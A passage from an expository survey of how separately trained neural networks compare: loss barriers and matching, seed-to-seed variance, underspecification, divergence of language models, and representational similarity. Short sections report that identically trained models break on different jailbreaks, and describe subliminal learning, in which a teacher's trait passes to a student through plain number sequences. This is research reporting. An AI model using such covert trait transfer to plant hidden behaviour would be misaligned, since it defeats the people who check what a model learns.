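Allowing one bend in the path between two networks lowers the barrier further. In *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 models of about 30 million weights on five text collections. They compared two optimizers (the rules that turn gradients into weight changes), the long-standard AdamW and the newer Muon. After learned matching, the barrier between two models trained with the same optimizer was 0.18 to 0.45 along a straight line and 0.01 to 0.06 along a path with one trainable bend.

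Allowing one bend in the path makes the test easier to pass, because training can freely adjust all the weights at the bend. A low barrier then shows only that the loss stays low along straight paths from some third network to each of the other two.

Zhang and colleagues also connected an AdamW model to a Muon model by such a path. AdamW produces weight matrices with a few directions that are much stronger than the rest, while Muon spreads the strength more evenly. Along the path, one pattern gradually changed into the other while the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55. Two good solutions can therefore lie in one connected low-loss region even if they differ in a way that no reordering or rotation can remove.

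Separately trained small networks aren't guaranteed to be connected by a path of low loss. Zhang and colleagues constructed a problem for a network with two hidden neurons in which, with suitable settings, the perfect solutions favored by AdamW and those favored by Muon lie in separate regions. Any continuous path between the two regions reaches a loss of at least ½. They also proved that for wide enough networks with one hidden layer, the perfect solutions that satisfy a single optimizer's constraint on the size of the weights form one connected set.

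Yao and colleagues extended the search for curved paths to two models that are not classifiers: a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions. They moved a few layers of one trained network slightly toward the other, rescaled the weights to restore their usual spread, and retrained the network until its loss was low again. They repeated this until they had nearly reached the second network, though some layers never matched it exactly. This is evidence that low-loss regions also extend far in generative models. But because they retrained the network at every step, its solution could change along the way, so the path does not show that the two original networks had the same solution.

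### What a low barrier can and cannot show

Learned matching minimizes the loss on the path, so a low barrier may be due partly to the search and partly to the networks. For Pythia-160M, the search can adjust at least 884,000 numbers describing the rotation of the residual stream and the changes to the values inside the attention heads. It used about 410 million tokens of Wikipedia text, counting repeats.

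The resulting path seems to be tuned to that kind of text. On the test portion of the Wikipedia text, the two original Pythia-160M models had perplexities of 71.3 and 64.7, while a blend of nine tenths of one and one tenth of the other had 45.4, much better than either. Without matching, the same blend had 140.7. The transformations cannot change what the two original models compute, but they determine the direction of the line between them, and the search evidently found a direction that improves performance on Wikipedia text. This makes the barrier look lower, because the formula compares the worst blend with the original models, not with the best blend. From the best blend to the worst, the loss rises by 0.60 for Pythia-160M, more than three times its barrier, and by 0.48 for Pythia-6.9B.

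Blends also did much worse on tasks the search did not use. The percentages in the table are the shares of questions Pythia-1B answered correctly.

| Test | Original model | Blend without matching | Blend after learned matching of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 83.9% | 35.5% | 64.4% |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 56.7% | 29.1% | 37.2% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 71.0% | 54.4% | 56.4% |

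Matching recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy on SciQ, under a third on ARC-Easy and about an eighth on PIQA. Li and Shen acknowledge that a low barrier on Wikipedia text does not mean that the blend keeps the models' other abilities.

The poor results of weight matching suggest the same conclusion. If two networks were almost identical apart from their coordinates, comparing their weights should be enough to align them, but weight matching left a barrier of 6.04 for Pythia-160M and made no real difference for ViT-Large. These results are not conclusive, because weight matching finds only approximate solutions and small errors can accumulate over many layers. But they mean the evidence for a shared solution is weaker for these large models than for the small ones Theus and colleagues trained.

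Still, when Theus and colleagues started learned matching without weight matching, a barrier remained after 15 passes over the data, whereas with weight matching it disappeared after one or two. So weight matching, which compares weights without using the loss, had already found something useful about how the networks correspond, and learned matching does not simply create the connection.

Kiss and colleagues found further evidence of this in ResNet-20 classifiers at 16 times the standard width, which they paired by weight matching alone. After matching, mixing a tenth of network B into network A raised A's accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, a small gain but consistent over 50 pairs. Without matching, the same mixture lowered A's accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving A the same distance in a random direction had no effect. But at the standard and double widths, the barriers stayed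 large even after matching.

A low barrier can also arise without any correspondence between the networks. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, blended very wide image classifiers without matching them first. For a VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, the halfway blend was only 1.3 percentage points less accurate than the original networks, compared with 7.0 points after weight matching. Randomly reordering the neurons did no harm either, so the blend did not depend on pairing similar neurons.

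It worked because the two computations coexisted in one network. Suppose that A computes max(0, x₁ − x₂) with its first neuron, B computes max(0, x₂ − x₁) with its second neuron, and all the other weights are zero. Halfway between A and B, every weight has half its original value, and the output is

¼ · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ¼ · max(0, x₂ − x₁) = ¼ · |x₁ − x₂|

The blend computes the sum of the two functions, divided by four. Scaling down all of a classifier's logits doesn't change which label is most probable, but it makes the predictions less confident, which changes the loss. Ito and colleagues therefore rescaled the logits before measuring the barrier.

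Real networks behave this way only if their active neurons rarely overlap. Ito and colleagues achieved this by training very wide networks with strong weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero and leaves most neurons nearly inactive. Each network's weights then hardly respond to the other's signals. With weight decay 30 times weaker, the barriers were large again.

In the follow-up *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026), Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai searched for the order of neurons that minimizes interference between two networks. This made blending work at much smaller widths. On CIFAR-10, two VGG-11 networks of standard width averaged 86.7% accuracy. Their halfway blend reached 60.9% without matching, 80.4% after weight matching and 87.1% with the new method.

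The same method can combine networks trained on different classes. The researchers trained one ResNet-20 on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on the other five, so that each of the five outputs stood for two classes. They reordered one network's neurons and added the two networks' weights. The combined network gave the right output for 83.3% of pictures from all ten classes, compared with 79.5% when they averaged the logits of the two separate networks. The two original networks differed by more than a symmetry, because they had learned to recognize different objects.

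Low loss after combining weights therefore has at least two possible causes, and measuring the barrier alone cannot distinguish them. Low loss after weight matching favors the shared-solution explanation, because weight matching pairs similar neurons. Learned matching uses whatever transformation lowers the loss, so its low loss could in principle come from either cause.

A low barrier also doesn't mean that the matched networks compute the same function. Kiss and colleagues' ResNet-20 networks at 16 times the standard width had an average accuracy of 95.0%, but averaging the logits of two of them raised accuracy to 95.8%. The two networks' outputs must therefore differ, as the outputs of Kim and colleagues' language models did.

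## Equal scores with different predictions

Separately trained networks still give different outputs after matching, but their scores are nearly equal. This is partly because scores are averaged over test items, whatever the weights are.

If, as before, two classifiers are each 90% accurate and make independent errors, exactly one of them is right on about 18% of items (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 1,800 items on a test of 10,000. Only these items can make their scores differ, since the classifiers are both right or both wrong on the rest. Either classifier is equally likely to be the one that is right on each of these items, so their scores typically differ by about √1,800, or 42 items, which is 0.42 percentage points. Each classifier's own accuracy would vary by about 0.3 points between random tests of this size. On a test of a million items, the typical difference would shrink to 0.04 points, but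 exactly one classifier would still be right on about 18% of the items.

### Easy and hard items

Real test items are not equally hard. Let εᵢ be the share of training runs that get item i wrong, and suppose that within a run, an error on one item says nothing about errors on others. With n items,

variance of the accuracy = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

share of contested items = (2/n) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

The variance is therefore the contested share divided by 2n. Items that all runs get right or all runs get wrong add nothing to either quantity.

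Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, checked the independence assumption by training a small ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%. Under that assumption, the standard deviation of accuracy calculated from the error rates of individual pictures was 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. The network classified one picture correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. It classified both correctly in 21.83%, close to the product of the two rates.

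By the formula above, a standard deviation of 0.145 points means that any two runs differ on about 4.2% of the 10,000 pictures, with one run right and the other wrong. Each network makes about 558 errors, and another network makes roughly 350 of the same ones and gets the other 210 pictures right. If every picture were equally hard, two runs would differ in this way on 10.5% of the pictures.

Jordan's most accurate run beat the least accurate by 1.4 points, but the differences between runs hardly carried over to new pictures. When Jordan split the test set in half, the best quarter of the runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited similar pictures would vary by only 0.033 points from run to run.

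This stability depends on training well. After only four passes over the data, Jordan measured a standard deviation of 0.56 points, while independent errors would have given 0.22, so some of those networks really were better than others. Fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large on a small data set was also unstable, with an underlying standard deviation of about 2 points. Das and colleagues found much larger differences between starting sizes under plain SGD, but removed nearly all of them by combining larger steps with a penalty on large weights.

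### Why early studies seemed to conflict

Two studies from 2019 appear to disagree about how similar separately trained networks are. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found in *Deep Ensembles* that networks trained from different random starts made clearly different predictions. Snapshots from a single training run agreed much more closely, as did networks sampled from the region around one trained network. They concluded that different starts lead to different functions, and that this is why averaging the outputs of several networks works so well.

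Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019) emphasized the similarity between networks' predictions in *Let's Agree to Agree*. For each ImageNet picture, they counted how many of 27 ResNet-50 networks classified it correctly. For most pictures, nearly all the networks were right or nearly all were wrong. With independent classifiers of the same accuracy, the counts would have clustered around the average. The networks also learned the pictures in nearly the same order, even when trained on separate random samples of the data.

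Fort and colleagues compared networks trained from different seeds with snapshots of one run, which rarely disagree, whereas Hacohen and colleagues compared them with independent classifiers, which often disagree. Jordan's networks lie between these baselines, with 4.2% of the pictures contested against 10.5% for independent classifiers of equal accuracy. Fort and colleagues' smaller networks were also only 64% and 71% accurate, so they could disagree on far more pictures.

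The agreement comes largely from the data. Natural data sets contain some examples that are easy for almost any network and some that are hard for all of them. Hacohen and colleagues built artificial image sets on which networks from different seeds learned the examples in different orders, and the same happened when they shuffled the labels of an ordinary data set.

Two networks with the same error rate can in principle disagree on any share of inputs from zero to twice that rate. In tests on small images, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the share was close to the error rate itself. For networks trained on the same data with different seeds, the error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement.

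Jiang and colleagues explained the rule by calibration. If the networks are calibrated as a group, then among pictures that 70% of them label "cat" and 30% label "dog", 70% really show cats and 30% show dogs. A randomly chosen network is wrong on these pictures with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. Two randomly chosen networks disagree with the same probability, by the same calculation. They proved that calibration implies the rule in general, but they did not explain why trained networks are calibrated.

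The rule fails when networks share mistakes, because a shared mistake raises the error rate but not the disagreement rate. For example, the 50 ImageNet classifiers in the next experiment had an error rate of 24.1% but disagreed on only 16% of the pictures.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, attributes the success of averaging predictions to training runs with different seeds ending in separate regions with high loss between them. Reordering neurons can remove much of this barrier, so it is weak evidence that the networks compute different functions.

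### Many good models for one problem

Statisticians knew about this problem before deep learning. In 2001, Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. One of his examples was predicting an outcome using five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and several choices can fit the data almost equally well while leading to quite different conclusions about which variables matter.

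Marx and colleagues (2019) used the term predictive multiplicity for equally accurate models that give conflicting predictions for the same case. Suppose a bank's lending model is 90% accurate and retraining it with a new seed produces another model with the same accuracy. If the two models' errors were independent, 18% of applicants would get a different decision from the retrained model.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied how models behave on inputs unlike the training data. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on ordinary test data. These models may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, and their ordinary test scores give no reason to prefer one.

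In their main image experiment, they trained 50 ResNet-50 classifiers on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 on the usual 50,000 test pictures and on artificially damaged copies of them. The last column of the table gives the largest standard deviation possible at that accuracy if errors were independent.

| Test pictures | Average accuracy | Standard deviation over seeds | Most that independent errors allow |
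|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.9% | 0.11 points | 0.19 points |
| Brightness changed | 60.7% | 0.3 points | 0.22 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points | 0.18 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points | 0.13 points |
| Contrast changed | 9.1% | 0.8 points | 0.13 points |

On the original pictures, the spread in accuracy across seeds is small enough to be chance. On pixelated pictures, it is 13 times the largest value that independent errors could produce, so some seeds must have produced networks that handle pixelated pictures better in general. Accuracy on the original pictures did not usefully predict which ones, since its correlations with accuracy on pixelated pictures were weak and zero was within the margin of error for each.

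The networks' results on pixelated pictures varied between seeds because the training data did not determine how to treat such pictures. If the data had taught every network the wrong thing, all 50 should have failed in about the same way. A combination of weights can be soft for ordinary pictures, so that training barely constrains it, but stiff for pixelated ones, where its value matters a great deal.

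D'Amour and colleagues also tested the ResNet-50 networks on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and places. Pairs of networks disagreed on 51% of these pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ordinary test pictures from the same 113 classes. The spread in accuracy on ObjectNet was only 0.2 points, but a permutation test showed that randomly distributed errors would produce one that large only about once in 500 times. The spread on the ordinary pictures would arise by chance about one time in five.

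Larger models and more data reduced these differences but did not remove them. The same researchers fine-tuned 30 copies of a bigger classifier that had been trained on 300 million pictures. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, and pairs disagreed on 6.4% of the pictures. All 30 started from the same pretrained weights, which may partly explain why they agreed this often. Still, the standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points on pictures with changed contrast, compared with 0.09 on the originals.

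The problem also arises in medicine. Ten networks for detecting eye disease differed only in the random weights at the start of fine-tuning. Their performance varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set.

### Language models that diverge while they improve

The loss of a language model is similarly stable. For models with 300 million weights, Kim and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.008 over five runs with different starting weights and data order. It was about 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did.

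The predictions behind these losses differ far more, as one can work out from the gain from averaging. If K models give token v the probabilities p₁(v), …, p_K(v), averaging their logits gives

p̄(v) = exp[(log p₁(v) + … + log p_K(v)) / K] / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Whichever token turns out to be right, the combined model's loss is the average loss of the single models plus log Z. Z is at most 1, so the loss cannot rise. The gain, −log Z, is exactly the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the single ones. Kim and colleagues' eight models together gained 0.25 over the best single model of that size, so a typical model's predictions must lie at least that far from the combined prediction. This is 30 times the standard deviation of the loss. These models trained repeatedly on only 200 million tokens, so the gap might be smaller with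 more text.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured such differences throughout training. They used PolyPythia, a public collection of language models trained several times with different seeds, and compared models from five seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. For 4,662 tokens of text, they calculated the KL divergence between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. The loss fell steadily, but the divergence went through four phases.

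| Training steps | What the models predict | Divergence between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly equal probabilities for all tokens | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each token is overall | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | Tokens that begin to depend on the context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | Tokens that depend on more of the context | Falls slowly, except in the smallest models |

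Two models can both improve while their predictions become less alike. Suppose there are two equally common contexts, each with two possible next words, only one of which is correct. Both models start by giving each word 50%, so each has a loss of 0.69 and the divergence between their predictions is zero. Model A then learns the first context and gives its correct word 90%, while model B does the same for the second. Both losses fall to 0.40, but the divergence rises to 0.44. Once each model has also learned the other context, both losses are 0.11 and the divergence is zero again.

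Predictions from different seeds came back together faster in larger models, consistent with the variance between seeds falling with width. In the smallest models they did not come back together, and they ended training about as far apart as they had been at the start, when all outputs were close to uniform. This suggests that a model needs a certain size before different seeds settle on the same predictions.

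The models trained from different seeds made similar predictions on common words and function words such as "the" and "of", but agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, their predictions were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Since common words make up much of any text, two models can have nearly the same average loss and still differ on the names and technical terms a user may need them for.

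Fehlauer and colleagues also found the later phases in BERT models trained with different seeds, and all four phases in a test of grammatical judgments. The final phase began when the Pythia models became better at using earlier parts of a text, but the timing alone doesn't show that this ability caused the models to converge.

### Testing a single trained copy

Differences between pretraining runs also affect safety behavior. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that models' refusal rates on individual prompts had an average correlation of 0.984 between copies of one pretraining run and 0.811 between runs with different pretraining seeds.

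Test results for one trained network are good evidence about that network and exact copies of it. If the training recipe is stable and new inputs resemble the test, they are also good evidence about the average score the same recipe would reach with another seed. They are much weaker evidence about which items a retrained network would get wrong, or how it would handle unusual inputs. A developer who retrains a model from scratch therefore needs to repeat the detailed tests even if the overall score has not changed. More of the old results should carry over if the developer fine-tunes the same pretrained model again.

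The random seed can also mislead comparisons between methods. Two ResNet-50 networks trained with D'Amour and colleagues' recipe, differing only in their seeds, would typically score about 3.4 points apart on pixelated pictures. A researcher who trains one network with an old method and one with a new method could easily mistake a gap like this for an improvement.

Training a second copy of a network and comparing the two copies' predictions can reveal high error without labeled data. Two classifiers can disagree on at most twice their average error rate, so the 51% disagreement on ObjectNet guarantees an average error of at least 25%. The true error was 74%, because the networks also shared many mistakes. High disagreement is therefore a reliable sign of high error, but networks that rarely disagree may still be wrong.

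### Learning from another network's outputs

Distillation, which trains one network on the outputs of others, can remove some of the differences between seeds. Kim and colleagues trained a single model of 300 million weights on text from their eight models, mixed with some of the original text. The single model kept 83% of the gain from averaging, so a model of that size can represent most of what the eight learned together.

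Distillation can also reveal differences that an ordinary score misses. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" language model a trait, such as a liking for cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then trained a "student" model on only the numbers from the teacher's output. The student often began to name cats as its favorite animal. The effect did not appear when the two models came from different random starting weights, which suggested that it required shared ones.

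The rates gᵢ(x), which measure how fast the output for input x changes with weight i, show why shared starting weights help. Suppose that the teacher gains the trait through one small gradient step that changes each weight i by Δwᵢ. Its output for an unrelated input x then shifts by

s(x) = g₁(x)Δw₁ + g₂(x)Δw₂ + …

A student with the same starting weights copies this shift by changing each weight in proportion to s(x)gᵢ(x). The effect on the trait is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by Δwᵢ. This sum is proportional to s(x)², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher on any input moves the student toward the trait or leaves the trait unchanged.

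A student from another seed has different rates. The same calculation then gives s(x)s′(x), where s′(x) is the shift that training for the trait would have caused in the student's own output for x. If the two networks' shifts are unrelated, these products average zero and nothing passes on. If the shifts are partly alike, a weak version of the trait should pass. (This leaves out whatever the student would learn from a teacher without the trait.)

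In two 2026 papers, researchers disagreed about which case applies. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argues that the link between a trait and the numbers is as arbitrary as the output of a random network, so a teacher and student can have the same link only if they share a starting point. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes transfer as most consistent between copies of one model, but possible between different models if the teacher is asked about a broad range of topics.

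The most direct test is in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, which varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Students learned from number sequences produced by teachers with a favorite animal. The researchers counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference for that animal than every student of a teacher without a favorite. The table covers Pythia-160M and its variants. The last column is the median rise in the probability of naming the animal among the students counted in the middle column.

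| What the teacher and student shared | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among these |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Traits can therefore pass between models without shared starting weights, but sharing them makes a large difference when the student sees only numbers. The 19% in the last row is far more than chance would produce, though the typical effect is tiny. Traits also passed between models of different sizes and designs. Some of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training on numbers, which also damaged the students' general language ability.

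Transfer can cross seeds in part because some of the signal is simple. The researchers replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In three Pythia-160M variants, these still produced 40% to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model. In four models from the OLMo family, they produced only 5% to 36%.

When students instead learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities, every one came to favor the animal more than its comparison student did, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage. Whether the student needs to share the teacher's weights therefore depends partly on how much of the teacher's output it sees.

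The effect also depends on the training method. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it disappeared when all of the student's weights were trained, and appeared only with small add-on adapters of a suitable size. The effect also weakened or vanished when the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer when all weights are trained, but it used a much smaller model and gave the teacher its trait in a different way.

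These experiments compare how networks change, which a test score does not measure. Two language models with almost the same loss can respond very differently to the same further training, and each model's response depends partly on its initial random weights.

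## Whether networks that behave alike also compute alike

Networks with equal scores can reach their answers using the same or different features, algorithms, and placements. The features are the properties of the input that the neurons' activity represents. The algorithm is the series of steps that turns those features into an output. The placement is which neurons and weights carry out those steps.

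The six-weight network from the first section represents two features, how far x₁ exceeds x₂ and how far x₂ exceeds x₁, and adds them. Swapping its neurons changes only which neuron represents which feature. But if the inputs are never negative, a network with three neurons can compute |x₁ − x₂| as 2·max(0, x₁ − x₂) − max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂). Inputs 3 and 1 give 4 − 3 + 1 = 2, and inputs 1 and 3 give 0 − 1 + 3 = 2. This network has the same outputs as the first but uses different features and a different algorithm.

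### Comparing internal activity

Matching compares networks through their weights. Researchers can also compare the activity inside them, which doesn't require pairing up neurons. A common measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019. In its linear form, it works as follows:

1. Give both networks the same n inputs and record the activity of one layer in each.
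2. Subtract each neuron's average activity over the inputs.
3. For every pair of inputs, multiply the two activities neuron by neuron and add up the products. This gives a table K for the first network and a table L for the second, which record how similarly each network responds to any two inputs.
4. Calculate the cosine between the two tables, treating each as one long list:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

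Individual neurons don't appear in the tables, so reordering the neurons or rotating the whole layer's activity doesn't affect CKA. Neither does multiplying all the activity by one constant.

Rescaling a single neuron can lower the CKA between two networks that compute the same function. On the inputs (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1), the six-weight network and its swapped copy have a CKA of 1. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the function stays the same, but the CKA with the original falls to 0.80. According to Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Kornblith and colleagues accepted this because they thought the relative sizes of activations matter for the task. However, CKA doesn't account for how later layers use the activations, so a very active neuron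 dominates its table of similarities between inputs even if the neuron's outgoing weight is tiny.

CKA is also biased upward in wide networks. If two layers of d neurons have unrelated random activity, their CKA on n inputs is about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 for 1,024 neurons and 1,024 inputs. This bias affected one of the best-known claims about convergence.

### The case for convergence

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues asked whether different neural networks learn the same representations. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as a source of the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. A circuit is a group of neurons and weights that together do one job.

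*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that as vision models and language models grow, they measure the distance between data points in increasingly similar ways. Two pictures close together in a vision model's activity would then tend to have captions close together in a language model's. Huh and colleagues conjecture that images and text are different views of one world, and that models trained on either will converge on similar representations of it. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

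Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the test on 1,024 captioned pictures and 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model. To correct the bias, they repeatedly shuffled the captions so that pictures and captions no longer matched, and recalculated the similarity each time. They took the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded as the new zero. If that score is 0.5 and the real score is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

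They applied the same correction to the search over layers. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. For models with 30 and 40 layers, that gives 1,200 chances of a high score, and the number grows with depth.

After these corrections, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, and its correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for a measure based on nearest neighbors stayed at about 0.85. For each input, this measure lists the ten closest inputs in each model and calculates the share that appear on both lists, which would be about 1% for unrelated models. So more capable models were more alike in which inputs they placed close together, but Gröger and colleagues found no such trend for the distances themselves.

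Other critics accept only a weaker version of the original claim. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also links performance to similarity only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions against reading the result simply as local agreement without global agreement, because local and global measures also differ in what they compare. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older philosophical difficulty, the disjunction problem. If some activity occurs with both dogs and distant wolves, the correlation alone doesn't determine whether the activity represents dogs or dogs-or-distant-wolves. Two networks could therefore have very similar activity without representing the same thing.

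These tests compare models that differ in design and training data. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about networks that differ mainly in their seeds. It examines a small transformer with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads. For each of many tokens, the paper estimates whether changes to a head that raise the model's overall loss also tend to raise its loss on that token. If they do, this suggests that the head helps predict the token. The resulting 16 numbers per token are then used to place the tokens on a two-dimensional map.

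Tokens of the same kind, such as word endings, numbers or repeated phrases, formed distinct regions of the map. In four models with different starting weights and data order, each kind tended to appear in the same region, and the maps developed similarly during training. This suggests that the models divide up text in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about what each head does, because about 95% of the variation in the main model's values lay along a single direction, which roughly follows the average over all the heads.

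### Two ways to add on a clock

The best-known evidence that neural networks can behave alike but compute differently comes from ones that learn modular addition, which wraps around as on a clock. With modulus 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used modulus 59 and described two algorithms that both reach perfect accuracy. Each starts by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, neighbors are 30° apart, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°.

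| Step | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| Place the inputs on the circle | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) | (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1) |
| Combine them | Multiply coordinates to add the angles: (0.87, 0.50) | Average the two points: (0.25, 0.07) |
| Find the angle of the answer | 30° | 15°, which absolute values turn into about 27° |
| Choose the nearest number | 1, at 30° | 1, at 30° |

The clock algorithm uses the trigonometric rules for adding angles. If the inputs are at angles A and B, the result has coordinates cos A cos B − sin A sin B and cos A sin B + sin A cos B. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one input by those of the other, which attention can do because its scores and the values they multiply both depend on the input.

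The pizza algorithm needs no such multiplication. The midpoint between two numbers lies on a line through the center at half the angle of their sum. For 10 + 3 it is at 15°. For 5 + 8, which is also 1, it is at 195°, on the opposite side of the same line. The network therefore has to double the angle and treat opposite points alike. If the midpoint is (p, q), the following two numbers do this approximately:

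|p| − |q| and (|p + q| − |p − q|)/√2

For 10 + 3, they are 0.18 and 0.09, which give a point at about 27°. Two neurons that use max(0, z) are enough to compute an absolute value, as in the six-weight network.

This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is the center. Both 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 end up there, although the answers are 8 and 10. Even with modulus 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite, nearly opposite pairs cause errors. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. One pizza network reached 32.8% accuracy with a single circle and 91.4% with three, while a clock network reached 100% with three.

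Zhong and colleagues found the pizza algorithm in transformers with constant attention scores and the clock algorithm in ordinary ones. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, the networks switched fairly sharply from one algorithm to the other, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Which algorithm a network learned therefore depended more on its design than on its random seed. But only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used lines and more complicated curves that the researchers did not fully analyze.

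### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues dispute that clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. They examined one network of each kind, both published by Zhong and colleagues, and looked at all the neurons for one circle together. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons' summed inputs, and the points formed the disc that the pizza algorithm predicts. They then trained hundreds of networks and found a statistical distance of about 0.02 between ordinary transformers and those with constant attention. Both were about 0.1 from a simpler network that just adds the two inputs' coordinates. They conclude that the pure clock algorithm is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

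They also looked at later stages of the computation. In both the clock and pizza networks, the neurons for one circle were most active when the two inputs were close together on it. Zhong and colleagues had treated this pattern as the mark of the pizza algorithm. In networks of one to three layers, the activity in both types of network formed nearly the same shapes from layer to layer, and the logits for one circle formed a ring.

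However, Zhong and colleagues had measured a difference in the total scores. In their pizza network, the score of the right answer depended strongly on how far apart the two inputs were on the circle, and in their clock network it depended much less on this distance. The two networks may therefore differ in degree, but they have far more in common than their original names suggest.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes what the networks have in common at a more general level. Suppose one circle places the numbers 0 to 11 at steps of 120°, so that 0, 3, 6 and 9 share a point. A number's position then gives its remainder after division by 3. On a second circle with steps of 90°, the position gives the remainder after division by 4. For 10 + 3, both remainders are 1. By the Chinese Remainder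 Theorem, only one number from 0 to 11 has this pair of remainders, so the answer modulo 12 is 1.

A prime such as 59 has no exact groups of this kind, so each circle only narrows the answer down to a set of likely candidates. The score of a candidate k is then the sum over circles

cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + cos(2πf₂(k − a − b)/n) + …

where a and b are the inputs, n is the modulus, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the circles' frequencies, which set the size of the steps between consecutive numbers. The right answer gets the highest possible value, 1, from every circle. Wrong answers do well on some circles and badly on others, so their contributions partly cancel. This is another case of averaging. McCracken and colleagues proved that a randomly chosen set of frequencies is very likely to work if its size grows in proportion to the logarithm of n.

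With modulus 59, there are 29 different frequencies and 3,654 ways to choose three of them, so two networks can follow the same general algorithm with entirely different features.

### Same features, different weights

Networks can also have the same features but store them differently. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary training with grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later becomes accurate on new ones. Larger starting weights produced grokking on the same data. Both kinds of training led to the same features. In networks trained on modular addition, nearly every neuron specialized in one frequency. In networks trained to classify patterns of tiny magnets as ordered or disordered, the neurons' activity tracked the energy of the pattern.

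The networks used very different numbers of weights to represent the same features. With suitable settings, the ordinarily trained modular-addition network kept nearly all its accuracy after removing 95% of its weights, making it about five times as compressible as the best grokked networks. This advantage depends on the training settings, since it disappeared when the batch size was raised from 64 to 200. The neurons in the most compressed networks were also less clearly specialized, so the features of those networks were only roughly the same.

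### Same outputs, different activity

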